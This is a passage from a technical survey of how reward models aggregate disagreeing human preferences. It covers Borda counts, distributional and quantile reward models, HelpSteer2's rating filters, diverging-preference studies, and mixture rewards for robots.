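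Regression on the ratings averages the scores, so the policy selects C when it is a good compromise and otherwise selects A or B, each of which fully satisfies half the users. If both groups rate C at 3, the averages tie as well. One might still prefer C because it treats everyone equally, but the average does not depend on how utility is distributed. Halpern and colleagues mention *Nash welfare*, which multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them and would favour C here by 9 to 5.

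Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this failure. For example, suppose raters compare two replies, one of which is worth 0 to everybody. In the first scenario, the other reply is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the rest, so it is better on average. In the second, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so it is worse on average. The votes split evenly in both scenarios, so any ranking a training method produces from them will be wrong in at least one, even with unlimited comparisons.

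Random choice does not remove the difficulty. Halpern and colleagues explain that such a pair of scenarios can be constructed whenever the probability of choosing a reply is a nonlinear function of the difference in utility, as it is in the Bradley-Terry model. Random choice happens to help with the three answers, because if each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, C wins about 61% of its comparisons when it is good and 39% when it is bad.

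It misleads in a similar example by Shirali and colleagues, which concerns the length of summaries. The three types of user are equally common:

| Summary | First type | Second type | Third type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, yet it narrowly wins, with about 50.3% of the votes against each of the others. If users always chose what they preferred, it would win two thirds of the votes. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". The medium summary wins because votes don't measure how much the first two types cared. It was already one of the options, so no lengths were averaged, although the result looks like an average of the two lengths that people really wanted.

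The Borda count does not always favour broadly acceptable replies over polarising ones, although Halpern and colleagues describe it that way and repeat the usual criticism that it favours blandness. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example in which one strategy is never the best for any single query but has the highest utility overall, and the Borda count selects a different one.

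### The effect of the other replies in the data

The tie between A, B and C is also fragile, because a Borda count depends on which other replies the raters saw. Suppose C is the bad version, rated 2 by everyone, and the developer adds D, a slightly worse version of C that everyone rates 1.5. A and B still win half their comparisons. C wins half its comparisons with A and B and all of those with D, so it wins two thirds overall and comes first. The average ratings are still 3 for A and B and 2 for C. If the developer instead adds slightly worse copies of A and B, then A and B move ahead of C, even if C is the good version.

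Such near-copies are common because developers generate candidate replies with a language model, which often gives the same answer in different words. Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy, which gives each reply less weight the more other replies resemble it. The developer has to choose how to measure similarity.

Shirali and colleagues show that a small change in the comparison data can change which reply training favours. In one of their examples, two equally common types of user score three replies. The average scores are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second reply is best. Training on comparisons also favours the second reply when the third makes up 2% of the comparison data, but it favours the first when the third makes up 4%.

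Shirali and colleagues found a similar effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated scores for the four answers among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count ranked the third answer on the scale first, although no group ranked it higher than second. The average score ranked "not at all likely" first. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons changed the Borda winner. Because the scores came from a model of how people choose, not from ratings, the result is evidence that the two rules can disagree on realistic data, but not that the average found the right answer.

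### Distributional preference learning

If a single score hides disagreement, a reward model could output a distribution of scores instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this *distributional preference learning*. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $s(a)$ for each reply. It learns from ordinary comparisons, with the loss

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

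when a rater prefers $a$ to $b$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. A second, categorical version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores.

They first tested the idea on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, all raters gave an option a utility equal to its number. From 0.8 upwards, half the raters gave it twice its number and the other half gave it 0, so every option's expected utility still equalled its number. But option 0.5 has a Borda count of 0.6 and option 0.9 only 0.5, so ordinary training wrongly ranks 0.5 above 0.9. The distributional model correctly assigned a large spread to the options above 0.8.

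For a whole dataset, the measure of disagreement is

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]+E[s(a)^2]}.$$

This is the share of the variation in scores that the replies themselves account for, and the model attributes the rest to hidden context. The formula has the same structure as the earlier split into variance between and within modes, but here the groups are replies, and the variance within each group is disagreement among raters.

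Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the measure to a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had judged some of the replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward models were versions of Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, so the figures are of historical interest:

| Training data | $r^2$, mean and standard deviation | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
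| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the conflict between the two objectives without information about which objective applied to each comparison. The absolute values mean little, because 0.53 is the value for a single objective in one column and for the mixture in the other.

The researchers had also made the conflict stronger than it was in the original data by using GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. They did this because a model could often infer the objective from the original prompts, since most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke a harmful reply. The drop to 0.53 shows that the measure can detect a known conflict, but not how much conflict Anthropic's raters had produced.

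A developer can use the spread to avoid replies that divide raters, by ranking replies on a low percentile of their score distribution instead of the mean. The team tested this on 187 pairs of replies to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher in 25.1% of pairs. With the categorical model, ranking by the first percentile reduced this to 13.4%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was slightly lower than the ordinary model's (66.2% against 68.2%).

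The same caution would hurt the low-income students, because a cautious policy would leave out information about the Pell Grant. That information divides raters sharply, and the low percentiles of its score are negative because most students find it a nuisance. The theorem about comparisons also applies to distributional preference learning. If every pair is a tie, as with the three answers, a model that assigns equal means fits the data perfectly whatever spread it assigns, so it can't distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one.

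### How much average utility comparisons can lose

The theorem shows that comparisons can point to the wrong reply, but not how bad that reply might be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility a training method delivers. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. A parameter $\beta$ sets how consistent people are. At $\beta=10$, a person choosing between two replies whose utilities differ by 0.1 picks the better one about 73% of the time.

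If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

given enough possible replies. At $\beta=10$ this is about 5, so in the worst case the best reply is five times as good as what the method delivers. The worst case resembles the Pell Grant example. A small minority values one reply at 1 and the others at 0, while the majority values that reply at 0 and the others very slightly. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the minority so that every comparison is a tie, which leaves no trace of the best reply in the data.

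For the Borda count, they prove that the distortion is at most the square of this figure, or about 25 at $\beta=10$. *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a policy whose replies win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against the replies of any other permitted policy, and it doesn't compute scores.

The gap between the two methods widens when the policy must stay close to the reference model, as it does in practice. A reward model fits the most frequent comparisons best, and these may involve a reply that the reference model almost never gives. The reward model can then score the replies that the reference model does give in the wrong order. In such cases, distortion under standard training can grow exponentially with $\beta$, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee. These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues do not estimate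 how often similar cases occur. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether the best guarantee can hold for several overlapping groups of users at once, since a good average over everyone can hide a bad result for one group.

### Collecting more than one vote

These limits come from the data, so one response is to collect more from each person. Shirali and colleagues show that a second comparison from the same annotator is enough to correct training approximately. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences if utilities follow a simple linear model. Without an assumption of this kind, even complete rankings would not help with the three answers, because users rank C second whether they would rate it 4 or 2.

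Echenique and colleagues propose recording how long each choice takes. They use the *drift-diffusion model* from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence for one option or the other and decides when the total reaches a threshold. Stronger preferences tend to produce faster decisions. If one ignores the times, the model gives the same choice probabilities as Bradley-Terry.

The method codes each choice as +1 or −1 and multiplies it by a weight that depends on the response time. Echenique and colleagues derive the weight so that the product equals, on average, the person's true difference in utility, however strong the preference. This turns each anonymous vote into a very noisy rating. Ordinary least squares on these ratings recovers the average preference for the same reason that regression on real ratings does.

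In simulations, the error of Bradley-Terry training eventually stopped falling as data increased, while the new method's error kept shrinking. Another test used data from 98 people who had chosen between a smaller amount of money now and a larger amount later. On a measure of similarity to the true average preference, where 1 is a perfect match, the new method reached about 0.998 with 5,000 choices, and Bradley-Terry training levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Both scores were close to 1, so the practical gain in this case was small.

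The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold. If thresholds differed, someone who decides quickly by temperament would look like someone with strong preferences, so people's scales still couldn't be compared. For an assistant's replies, the recorded time would also include reading, which takes longer for long replies. The standard preference datasets don't record times.

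## Reward models trained on one-to-five ratings

Ratings keep some of the information about strength of preference that comparisons lose. If a reward model fits ratings with squared error, it should learn each reply's average rating. NVIDIA, the chip company, has trained reward models this way on its public dataset HelpSteer2. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe how about 1,000 American raters scored pairs of replies to more than 10,000 prompts, most of them from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Each reply received five scores on a five-point scale, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. (The dataset stores the scores as 0 to 4, which is the same scale with 1 subtracted.)

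The team built the reward model by adding a layer to a language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the end of a reply into five predicted scores, and the team trained the reward model to minimise the squared error of those predictions. Their largest version, with 340 billion parameters, scored 92.0% on RewardBench, the top result in June 2024. RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two replies the higher score.

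### How several ratings become one

At least three people rated each reply. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it. The team kept only the three ratings closest to one another, and the company that supplied the raters removed the work of people who often disagreed with the rest. Finally, the team dropped a prompt if the helpfulness ratings of either reply still differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of the samples. The final dataset excludes about half of the ratings collected.

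Wang, Dong and colleagues wanted to keep noise out of training, but acknowledge that raters can also disagree because their preferences differ. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the first round of collection to 0.791 in the final data, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clearer guidelines and the removal of disagreement each account for part of that rise.

After rating the two replies to a prompt, the raters also compared them directly, and NVIDIA later released these comparisons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) takes the mean of the three closest judgements and rounds it to a whole number, "in line with" HelpSteer2. Ratings of 3, 3, 3 and 3 have the same mean as ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5. A score of 3 is harmless in itself, but it ranks a reply that half the raters loved level with one that everybody found mediocre.

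HelpSteer2's rules often prevent even that kind of averaging. If the team applies them in the order described for the comparisons, they give these results:

| Ratings | Mean of all | Three closest | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 5, 5 | 3 | 1, 1, 5 or 1, 5, 5 | None (removed) |
| 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3.4 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
| 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 | 3 | 1, 1, 3 or 3, 5, 5 | 2 or 4 |

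Five raters who split three to two can therefore produce the same label as three raters who all gave a 5. Squared-error training then averages labels that already reflect the majority's rating.

Filtering removed even more of the disagreement from the comparison data. Raters chose a whole number from −3 (the first reply is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team removed 10% of the pairs because even the three closest judgements were more than 2 points apart. They also excluded the 22% of pairs whose average rating rounded to 0, such as −1, −1 and +1, because they considered these preferences too uncertain to train on. Yet these are the pairs that could have trained a reward model to score two replies about equally.

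### How often raters prefer different replies

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, analysed the individual ratings, including those that NVIDIA had filtered out. They also studied MultiPref, a dataset in which four people directly compared each of about 10,000 pairs of replies and could judge them tied. For HelpSteer2, they subtracted one reply's helpfulness score from the other's, treating a difference of 1 as a slight preference and 2 or more as a significant one.

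A pair of replies counted as *diverging* if raters disagreed about which was better, unless every judgement was a tie or a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, 24% of pairs diverged, and in MultiPref, 39% did. In 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of all MultiPref pairs, each reply had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

Disagreement about single replies is more common. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43% of replies in the unfiltered HelpSteer2 data had helpfulness ratings at least 2 points apart, and 24% had both low and high ratings. Some of this disagreement comes from raters using the scale differently. A strict rater who scores both replies to a prompt 2 points lower than other raters do widens the spread for each reply but still prefers the same one.

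Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately on which categories applied. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
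| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One reply refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

In one underspecified task, the user asks the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, which is a database program. One reply describes the server in the first person, while the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Both replies are reasonable interpretations of the request.

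Differences of style are more common than differences of interpretation. For a prompt about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one reply is 356 words long and the other is 53. The categories are based on what the researchers saw in the replies, not on reasons the raters gave, but they still make it hard to treat most of the disagreement as random mistakes.

### Scores for replies that divide raters

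Zhang and colleagues next trained reward models on each dataset, starting from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. For HelpSteer2, they trained one regression model on a single combined rating per reply and another on every individual rating. For each pair, they measured the gap between a model's scores for the two replies.

The model trained on combined ratings scored diverging pairs more like clear wins than like ties. The average gap between the two replies' scores was 1.57 on agreed pairs, where no rater rejected the majority's choice, and 0.86 on pairs that most raters called a tie. On diverging pairs it was 1.22, and on the subset where each reply had a rater who significantly preferred it, 1.34.

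Even a model that predicts averages well would show some gap. The researchers always subtracted the lower score from the higher, so random errors widen the average gap instead of cancelling out. That may be why even ties had a gap of 0.86. Raters in a diverging pair may also favour one reply on average. If three raters prefer a reply by +2, +2 and −1, the average preference is +1. Squared error favours predicting indifference only when the preferences average to zero, which depends on their size as well as their number.

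The model trained on all individual ratings had gaps of 0.68 on agreed pairs and 0.34 on ties, which are 57% and 60% smaller than those of the model trained on combined ratings. Because the extra ratings shrank both gaps by a similar proportion, they didn't make the model much better at telling wins from ties. Zhang and colleagues report that even after training on all labels, the gaps for diverging pairs were similar to those for agreed pairs.

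Bradley-Terry models did no better at recognising ties. On HelpSteer2, a model trained on combined labels gave its preferred reply an average 75% chance of winning when raters agreed and 67% when they tied. A model trained on all labels gave 72% and 63%. A larger public model from Skywork, tested on MultiPref, gave 84% and 76%.

### Why regression still picks a winner

Combining the ratings before training accounts for some of the reward models' decisiveness. Suppose one reply gets 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 and the other gets 3 from everyone. Their averages differ by only 0.4. The three closest ratings of the first reply are all 5, so its training label is 5 and the labels differ by 2. Zhang and colleagues describe this step as a majority vote, which also gives a 5 here. But if it were the whole explanation, training on every rating should have made diverging pairs look clearly different from agreed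 ones, and it did not.

The other likely cause is how models generalise. The conditional-mean result concerns repeated targets for the same input and assumes unlimited data. HelpSteer2 has only a few ratings for each reply, and the replies in the test are new. The model has to predict their ratings from those of similar replies it has seen, so it averages over similar replies as well as over people. If people in the training data usually preferred detailed answers, the model may score the long necklace answer well above the short one, even when the people who rated that pair were evenly divided.

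Length is a plausible cue for such predictions. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) warned in *HelpSteer*, the first version of the dataset, that reward models can learn to favour long but unhelpful replies. Zhang and colleagues add that raters tend to favour longer replies overall but often disagree about how much detail they want. In HelpSteer2, however, helpfulness ratings correlate at only 0.08 with reply length, compared with 0.94 with correctness. Signs of correctness may therefore matter more than length, but the experiments on diverging pairs do not establish which features produced the gaps.

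Removing samples that raters disagree on from training makes the problem worse, since the model then has few chances to learn what divides people. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) offers a similar explanation for its finding that the scores of language models, reward models and AI judges correlate much less with human ratings where raters disagree. Some of that drop would occur even if a model perfectly predicted what people think on average, because the average of a few widely spread ratings is an unreliable estimate of it.

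### Predicting the distribution of ratings

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models could detect disagreement. They used *AUROC*, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen diverging pair a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. For models that give each reply a single score, they treated a smaller gap between the two replies' scores as a sign of more disagreement. Preference accuracy measures how often a rater preferred the higher-scoring reply.

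| Model, on HelpSteer2 | Preference accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, combined ratings | 0.669 | 0.488 |
| Regression, all ratings | 0.675 | 0.481 |
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier method | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new method | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Five-point classifier | 0.659 | 0.648 |

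The regression scores' AUROC of 0.48 is nominally below chance. If the test set had the same share of strongly divided pairs as the full dataset, it contained about 75 of them, and an AUROC based on so few could easily vary by 0.04. So 0.48 is no different from guessing, while the classifier's 0.648 is clearly better. The classifier's slightly lower accuracy is within the variation expected from 500 pairs.

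A regression model that learned every average perfectly could still fail this test. The gap between its scores for two replies would be zero if everyone rated both replies 3, but also if one reply got 1, 1, 5 and 5 and the other got 5, 5, 1 and 1.

The classifier avoids this by predicting a probability for each of the five ratings. Let $q_k$ be the share of raters who gave a reply rating $k$, and $p_k$ the model's probability for that rating. Training minimises the *KL divergence*,

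$$\sum_{k=1}^{5} q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k},$$

which is zero when the probabilities match the shares. For ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5, the best prediction gives half the probability to 1 and half to 5. The model still ranks replies by their expected rating, here 3, so it keeps the average that regression would learn. But it also retains the spread. Zhang and colleagues detect divisive replies from the probabilities that the classifier gives to ratings of 1 and 5.

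MultiPref has comparisons but no ratings of single replies, so the researchers needed another method for it. Their mean-and-variance model gives each reply a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The difference between two replies $a$ and $b$ then has a bell curve with mean $\mu_a-\mu_b$ and variance

$$s_a^2+s_b^2-2\rho s_a s_b.$$

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for people rating similar replies alike. During training, the researchers set $\rho$ to the share of raters who called a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant. They divide the curve into bands, where a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 means a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 a slight preference and anything above 1.5 a significant preference, with matching bands on the negative side. The area in each band is the predicted probability of that judgement, and training minimises the KL divergence from the raters' judgements.

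Distributional preference learning, the earlier method in the table, uses only which reply won, so it cannot distinguish an evenly divided population from an indifferent one. The new method's bands separate the two cases. If two replies have equal means and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts ties 68% of the time and almost no significant preferences. With a standard deviation of 3, it predicts 13% ties and 62% significant preferences, split equally between the two replies. On MultiPref, the new method had an AUROC of 0.615 and an accuracy of 0.664, compared with 0.549 and 0.533 for the earlier one.

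These detectors are still weak. At 0.648, the classifier would score a random agreed pair as more divisive than a random divisive pair about a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest using such models to find divisive pairs, which developers could then remove or treat differently during training. Removing them would repeat HelpSteer2's filtering, but with a model's predictions instead of several human ratings.

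### Quantile and diffusion reward models

The classifier needs fixed rating categories. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, estimates *quantiles* instead. The 0.9 quantile of a reply's ratings, for example, is the value that 90% of them do not exceed. To estimate the quantile at level $\tau$, the model predicts a number $c$ and minimises

$$\ell_\tau(c,y)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-c) & \text{if } y\ge c,\\ (1-\tau)\,(c-y) & \text{if } y<c,\end{cases}$$

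where $y$ is the rating. At $\tau=0.9$, a prediction that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the prediction up. At $\tau=0.5$, the loss is half the absolute error and gives the median. For ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5, every quantile below the middle is 1 and every quantile above it is 5, so the two clusters remain visible.

Dorka keeps the language model fixed and trains a separate linear layer for each quantile of each attribute, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. A second network, trained on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, assigns a weight to each attribute based on the prompt. The model then takes the weighted sum of the attributes' values at each quantile level.

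Summing quantiles is different from mixing distributions, although Dorka calls the result a mixture distribution. Suppose everyone rates a reply 5 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and the weights are equal. Every quantile of the sum is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, so the predicted distribution puts all its probability at 3. A mixture would put half at 5 and half at 1. The method can therefore preserve disagreement about one attribute but average away a conflict between two attributes.

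On RewardBench, the quantile model scored 91.2%, compared with 90.8% for ArmoRM, a model of the same size that predicts several attributes by regression. The benchmark checks only which reply scores higher, so it gives little evidence about whether the predicted spread is right. Dorka also trained a policy with a reward that penalises low quantiles more heavily, and it produced fewer extremely bad replies. Like the low percentiles used in distributional preference learning, this penalty can also lower the score of a reply that a minority badly needs.

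Wang, He and colleagues assume no particular shape for the distribution of ratings. Their reward model is a small diffusion network attached to a fixed language model. In training, the researchers add random noise to a reply's ratings, and the network learns to predict that noise by minimising squared error. To score a new reply, the network starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps. Different starting noise can lead to different clusters of ratings, so repeated runs produce a distribution of ratings.

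The team compared the diffusion model's output with the individual ratings in HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, ratings would have to shift by 0.80 points on average to turn the predicted distribution into the actual one, compared with 1.03 points for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every reply. For correctness, the diffusion model did better than the baseline on this measure but slightly worse on two others.

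The model produced separated clusters for 63% of the replies that had both low and high helpfulness ratings. It also did so for 38% of the replies whose ratings were at most 1 point apart, so many of its clusters don't correspond to visible disagreement among raters. Some of the mismatch may come from its training data, because variation in an AI model's ratings need not match disagreement among people. The researchers used ArmoRM's collection of 569,000 samples, and Wang, Dong and colleagues list ArmoRM among the models trained on data generated by GPT-4.

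The predicted distribution added little when ranking replies. The team normally averages 32 runs into one score, which discards the spread. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each average raised accuracy at picking the best of 32 replies from 57.6% to 57.8%. The spread was more useful for deciding when not to choose. Leaving out the 30% of cases with the least certain predictions raised accuracy on the rest by an average of 2.8 points across five tests of correctness.

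In related work, *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains AI raters to predict the full distribution of human judgements instead of a single correct label. *Beyond Averages* (2025) takes a similar approach to ratings of how alike two texts are in meaning. Its best model predicted a probability for each rating and had a particularly clear advantage on the most ambiguous pairs.

### Regression in leading reward models

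NVIDIA used its two sets of judgements on the same replies to compare regression with Bradley-Terry training. Both kinds of model started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. Regression on helpfulness alone scored 93.0% on RewardBench. The best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch, which gave more weight to pairs with stronger preferences, scored 92.7%. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training, which ignores the strength of preferences, scored 91.5%.

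Comparisons also captured distinctions that the rating scale missed. In 45.5% of the pairs where both replies had the same helpfulness rating, the combined comparison still favoured one of them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues got their best result by training a regression model on the ratings and then on the comparisons. The second stage raised its score to 93.7%, and a final adjustment brought it to 94.1%, which put it first among more than 140 reward models on the leaderboard in October 2024.

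Regression is no longer the usual choice. Wang, He and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that the dominant designs are Bradley-Terry models and *generative* reward models, which write out a verdict in words. Across the five benchmarks they used, their own diffusion model averaged 66.2, NVIDIA's combined model averaged 67.8, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model trained on preference pairs, averaged 76.9. The data and starting models differ too much for these figures to show which loss works better, and the comparison mainly covers models with published weights. Companies that sell assistants seldom disclose enough about their preference data to show whether they still use ratings and squared error.

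## Robot rewards learned from people with incompatible aims

An assistant chooses among separate replies, but a robot can stop its arm anywhere between two places. A single reward learned from several people might therefore peak between the places they wanted, and a policy that maximises it would aim there. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The top shelf is for cooked meals, the middle one for fruit and the bottom one for toys, but the middle shelf is full, so the robot may knock other fruit off it. If one user wants the top shelf and another the bottom, a robot that aims halfway satisfies neither and may also drop the fruit.

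A robot trained by squared-error regression on the users' actions would aim halfway between their targets. A robot that learns one shared reward instead averages the users' scores for each outcome. Which outcome has the highest average depends on how quickly each user's satisfaction falls with distance from their target.

### When the average score peaks in the middle

Suppose the robot chooses a position $x$ on a line, and half the users want −1 and half want +1. If each user's utility is minus the squared distance from their favourite position, the average is

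$$-\tfrac12(x+1)^2-\tfrac12(x-1)^2=-(x^2+1),$$

which is highest at 0. Maximising this average is the same as minimising squared error on the users' favourite positions. With 70% of users at +1, the peak moves to 0.4, the same answer that regression gave for the drivers.

Other utilities behave differently. Let each user's utility be a bell curve of width $w$ around their favourite, $\exp(-(x\mp1)^2/(2w^2))$:

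| Utility | Average at −1 and +1 | Average at 0 | Position of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus squared distance | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Bell curve, width 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.004 | Very near −1 and +1 |
| Bell curve, width 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.54 | About −0.7 and +0.7 |
| Bell curve, width 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0 |

The two peaks merge when the width reaches 1, half the distance between the favourites. At smaller widths, 0 is the low point between the two peaks, although at a width of 0.9 the peaks have already moved some way towards each other.

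The midpoint wins in the first and last rows because the users tolerate it. With squared distance, a user who wants +1 loses 1 if the robot stops at 0 and 4 if it goes to −1, so everyone would accept the middle as a compromise rather than toss a coin between the ends. The narrow bell curve describes users for whom 0 is almost as useless as the opposite end, so maximizing their average score leads the robot away from 0.

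This calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the average utility, but robots usually learn from comparisons. A user who always prefers the closer of two positions votes the same way under all four utilities. If the positions offered are spread evenly between −1 and +1, position $x$ beats a share $(1+x)/2$ of them for one group and $(1-x)/2$ for the other. Averaged over the two groups, every position has a Borda count of one half, so the reward is flat. If users choose with some randomness, their votes reveal more about their utilities. When each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, 0 gets 61% of the votes against +1 under squared distance, but 39% under the narrow bell curve.

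### A reward too simple for two peaks

The midpoint can also win because the reward model cannot represent anything else. Take a *linear* reward, which multiplies the position by a weight, and suppose the weight is +1 for one half of the users and −1 for the other. The two weights average to zero. Comparisons give the same result, because the share of users who prefer position $a$ to position $b$ is

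$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(a-b)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(b-a)=\tfrac12$$

for every pair. The best single weight is therefore exactly 0, and the reward no longer distinguishes one position from another. Anything else in the reward then settles the matter. With a small cost for moving, a robot that starts at 0 stays there, even if both groups find 0 useless. If one group is larger, the weight takes that group's sign and the robot goes to that group's end of the line.

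With the square of the position as a second feature, the reward can peak inside the line, but only at one point. A developer who fits this reward to users with narrow tastes can get a midpoint, even though the users' own utilities would have ruled it out.

The choice of features matters as much as the linear form. In the banana task, Myers and colleagues give each shelf its own yes-or-no feature and weight, so even a single reward can score the top and bottom shelves above the middle one. If they had numbered the shelves 1 to 3 and used the number and its square as features, a reward with a single peak could have favoured the full middle shelf.

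### One reward or a mixture

Myers and colleagues replaced the single reward with several, one for each group of people. Their method scores *trajectories*, complete sequences of states and actions. Group $m$ has the linear reward $R_m(\xi)=\omega_m\cdot\Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ lists the features of trajectory $\xi$ and $\omega_m$ holds the group's weights. An unknown share $\alpha_m$ of the answers comes from that group, and the data do not identify which ones.

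People rank $K$ trajectories at a time. The *Plackett-Luce model* extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by treating a ranking as repeated choice. The person picks a favourite with probability proportional to $e^{R_m}$, then picks again from what remains, until nothing is left. For a mixture of $M$ groups, the probability of the ranking $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_K$ is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m\prod_{i=1}^{K}\frac{e^{R_m(\xi_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{R_m(\xi_j)}}.$$

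The fitting procedure searches for the weights and shares that make the observed rankings most probable. Neither it nor a Bradley-Terry model uses squared error. When a single reward fails on mixed groups, it fails because the model has only one reward, and changing the loss would not add another.

In simulations, 100 pairs of artificial experts each answered 15 queries with six trajectories per query. The error of the two-reward model fell as answers accumulated, while the median error of the single reward stayed roughly constant. This outcome was almost certain because the error was the sum of the squared distances from the learned weights to both experts' true weights. A single set of weights can't match two different experts, so its error can't fall below half the squared distance between their weights, which it reaches at the midpoint.

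The user studies are more informative. Twenty-four people ranked flights of a simulated lunar lander. Before each ranking, the screen told them either to land softly or to stay in the air as long as possible, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the learning algorithm did not see the instruction. In the banana task, 13 pairs of people with their own preferences ranked videos of a real robot. The measure is the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to people's actual rankings in a final test, so higher is better:

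| Model | Lunar lander | Banana task |
|---|---|---|
| Two rewards | −5.91 | −4.70 |
| Single reward | −8.23 | −5.21 |
| All 720 orders equally likely | −6.58 | −6.58 |

The last row, which is simple arithmetic, shows that the single reward did worse than guessing on the lunar lander. This baseline was crude. It added up the features of each top-ranked trajectory and rescaled the sum to a fixed length, so it could never represent indifference. A single reward fitted by likelihood could have shrunk its weights towards zero and scored about −6.58. The mixture still beats that score on the lander, but by much less than it beats the baseline in the table. In the banana task, the difference between the two models was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

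Myers and colleagues showed that a single reward badly predicts rankings from people with incompatible aims. They trained landing policies only on rewards from their mixtures, so their study doesn't show whether a robot guided by a single reward would choose something in between.

### What rankings reveal and pairs can hide

Rankings take more of people's time to collect than pairwise comparisons, but they can reveal groups that comparisons hide completely. Suppose half the users rank three positions left, middle, right, and the other half rank them right, middle, left. In a second population, nobody has a preference, and all six orders are equally common. Every pairwise vote splits evenly in both populations, so no amount of pairwise data can tell them apart. Rankings can, because the middle position always comes second in the divided population but only a third of the time in the indifferent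 one.

Myers and colleagues rely on a theorem from 2016 about how long the rankings must be. Rankings of $K$ items are enough to recover $M$ groups if

$$M\le\left\lfloor\frac{K-2}{2}\right\rfloor!$$

Under the theorem, rankings of six items are enough for two groups, and rankings of eight are enough for up to six groups. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one simulation, Myers and colleagues used six-item rankings with five groups, which the theorem doesn't cover, and the mixture still did well. It did about as well when they assumed seven groups, and significantly worse only when they assumed one.

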